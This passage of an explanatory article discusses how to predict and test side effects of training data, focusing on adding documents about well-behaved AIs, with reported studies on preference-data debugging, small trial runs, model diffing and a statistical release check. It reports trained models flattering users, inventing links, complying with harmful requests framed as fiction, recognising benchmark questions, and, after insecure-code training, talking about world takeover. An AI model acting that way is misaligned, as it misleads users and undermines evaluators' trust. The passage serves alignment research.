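The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its responses before and after. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). They explained 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

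The team measured the changes behind the 90% figure on prompts from Dolci itself, and preference training is designed to make a model's responses more like the preferred ones. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the method catches nine in ten side effects. Predicting that training on insecure code will make a model talk about taking over the world is a different problem, because that behaviour appears on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

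Still, the method found side effects that few people would have looked for. Some pairs rewarded the model for going along with harmful requests presented as fiction, and standard safety tests confirmed that the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also reports that the model learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to add links, almost always made up, when discussing sensitive subjects. It also became enthusiastic about writing a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

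The researchers tried several fixes, including removing examples, removing single tokens, and steering the model during training. In another, called reward shaping, they subtract a penalty from the training reward whenever a response shows the unwanted concept:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the concept appears, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ strengthens a concept instead.

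| Behaviour | Result of the best fixes |
|---|---|
| Too much formatting | Largely back to the earlier level, but targeting one kind also reduced others |
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping increased refusals fairly consistently in four models, without more refusals of harmless requests |
| Made-up links | Significant reduction, but not to the earlier level |
| Physics flattery, odd fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions | Lower on average, but not statistically significant |

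The fan fiction case shows why cleaning one dataset may not be enough. Training still made the behaviour more common after the team filtered out the relevant preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised finetuning data, which the model had trained on earlier.

Goodfire reports all these results and sells the method as part of its platform, Silico. Ai2 published an account in September 2026, but it describes Goodfire's experiments without repeating them, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that open data is useful. The claims are easier to check, though, because anyone can download the individual pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes.

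Alignment documents don't come in preferred and rejected pairs, but Tice and colleagues' sets of good-AI and bad-AI documents are close to that. A developer could compare the two sets to see which concepts differ besides the AI's conduct. If the good AIs also apologise more or mention their employers more often, the developer would know to test for those habits. Comparing both sets with ordinary web articles would show what the two sets have in common, such as the style of the model that wrote them.

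### Small trial runs

A developer can also train small models on the planned data and observe the results. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such results forecast those of larger runs. The team, led from Ai2, trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of pretraining data, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

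In one study that compared datasets in pairs, the dataset that did better in 150-million-parameter models also did better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The smaller models need only about 2% of the computing power of the larger ones. Fitting a curve through results from several model sizes and extending it predicted the better dataset no more accurately for the same computing power.

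Forecasts were much more reliable for some benchmarks than for others. Small models predicted results well on school science questions but poorly on questions about social situations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, forecasts barely beat chance until the trial used almost as much compute as the full run. Measuring the probability a small model gave to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, often improved forecasts. This raised forecast accuracy for two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%, but did not help for two mathematics benchmarks.

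An alignment developer should expect small trial runs to predict the better dataset less than 80% of the time. Some of the 25 datasets differ greatly in source and filtering, whereas a run with 1% added documents is nearly identical to its control, so chance can more easily change which of the two scores higher. Magnusson and colleagues also tested only capabilities. Dispositions may be harder to forecast, and the effects of filtering on calibration have reversed between small and larger models. Trial runs are more useful for finding severe damage and for learning which measures are too noisy to use.

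### Comparing the insides of matched models

A developer with two matched models can look for differences between them without knowing in advance what to test for. One method is to run the same text through both models and subtract one model's internal activity from the other's. The developer can then find which words the difference makes more likely, or add an amplified version of the difference to a model and read the text that model produces.

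*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests such tools on models that researchers have deliberately given a known quirk. The results depended on which model the researchers subtracted, such as the ancestor (the model before the training that added the quirk) or a sibling (a model with the same general training but without the quirk). They also depended on the training method and how the researchers generated the data. When the researchers regenerated the data for one quirk and retrained with three methods, the quirk was harder to read from the models' internals with all three, by widely varying amounts. If these tools find no change, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

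For alignment upsampling, the natural reference is a sibling trained without the aligned documents. Subtracting the ancestor's activity would mix the effect of those documents with the effect of everything else the model learned in the same stage. The two models should also start from the same checkpoint, because models with different initial parameters can represent the same concept differently, and the difference in their activity would then mean little. Comparing two controls with each other first would help show how large a difference chance alone produces.

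A developer can compare outputs in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues measured which concepts became more common in a model's responses after training. Comparing an upsampled model with its control this way, on a wide range of ordinary prompts, could reveal a habit that no benchmark covers.

### A check for one alignment-upsampling run

Suppose a developer plans to add 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs to a midtraining run of 50 billion tokens, as in one version of the original experiment. The developer can combine the methods above into a check to finish before releasing the model.

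The developer first builds the matched control, which starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and trains on the shared documents in the same order. The developer replaces the aligned documents with 500 million tokens on unrelated subjects, written by the same language models in the same formats. The full-length runs by Tice and colleagues had no control matched this closely. If the budget allows, a third group with no synthetic text would show the effect of machine-written text by itself.

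Before training, the developer writes down what to measure and how large a difference would count. Without a fixed list, the developer can too easily stop looking once the results seem good, or search through dozens of scores until one looks bad. The list should include at least these measures.

| Area | Test for both groups | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dialects | The same requests in several varieties of English | More refusals or worse answers for some speakers |
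| Capabilities | Each benchmark separately, including questions about AI | A loss that the average hides |
| Calibration | General questions, and forecasts of how often AI systems misbehave | Overconfidence, or too much trust in other AIs |
| Conflicting finetuning | Further training in which a few examples contradict the documents | Good behaviour that collapses, or misconduct that spreads further than in the control |

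The developer adds to this the possible side effects that a frontier model suggests after reading a sample of the documents, and the values whose directions are closest to or most opposed to the intended ones. Small trial runs can then show which measures are stable enough to keep.

Next, the developer trains several runs in each group with different seeds. Suppose that identical runs vary on some benchmark with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (Magnusson and colleagues saw up to 2 points at a billion parameters.) With $n$ runs in each group, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

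$$\text{SE}=1.5\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Now suppose the upsampled models score 4 points lower than the controls.

| Runs per group | Standard error of the gap | A 4-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.50 points | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.06 points | 3.8 |

If the documents had no effect, a gap of at least 1.9 standard errors would still appear about 6% of the time, or two or three times on a list of 40 measures. A gap of 3.8 standard errors would almost never appear by chance, provided the developer already knows how much runs vary. If the only estimate of that variation comes from the same eight runs, the probability is closer to 1%, which is still much better evidence than the smaller gap provides. One run in each group gives no estimate of the variation.

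Eight midtraining runs at $3,000 to $4,000 each would cost $24,000 to $32,000, less than one full run in the original experiment. They would not capture the variation that comes from pretraining, since all eight would start from the same checkpoint. Adding documents throughout pretraining would require eight full runs, which would cost about $280,000, so a developer would probably have to use smaller models or fewer seeds.

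All eight models then go through the same post-training, and the developer tests them before and after it. When a measure differs between the groups, two or three new runs in each group can confirm the difference. These runs are worth the money because, when many measures are compared, the largest differences are partly due to chance. Ye and colleagues' datasets had all passed a strict test, but a third failed it when tested again.

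Attribution makes sense only once chance has been ruled out, because tracing a chance difference will still produce a ranked list of documents. The developer can begin with kinds of documents instead of single ones. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers adding up influence estimates for each kind of text to see which kinds shaped a model's social reasoning. Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, a probe identified the preference pairs that had led Olmo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire reports that it worked better than gradient-based methods at a tenth of the cost, excluding the cost of training the probe.

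The last test is to retrain with the suspected documents replaced by other aligned documents, so that the total stays the same. For comparison, another set of runs should replace the same number of aligned documents chosen at random. If the side effect shrinks only when the suspected documents are removed, they probably caused it. In Goodfire's example, removing the flagged pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same pairs cut it by 78%.

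Sometimes no particular group of documents is responsible for a side effect. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many broad behaviours still appeared when a model was trained only on a narrow part of its finetuning data, such as coding examples. It suggests, as a best guess, that the training moved the model into an assistant-like mode and the behaviours came with it. Refusal was the main exception, which may be one reason Goodfire's example worked so well. If removing documents fails in an alignment-upsampling run, the developer could have a different language model rewrite the whole set, or use fewer documents and see whether the side effect falls faster than the benefit.

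Whichever version the developer chooses needs the full list of tests again, because a fix can have side effects too. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less bold text, it often used fewer tables and emoji as well.
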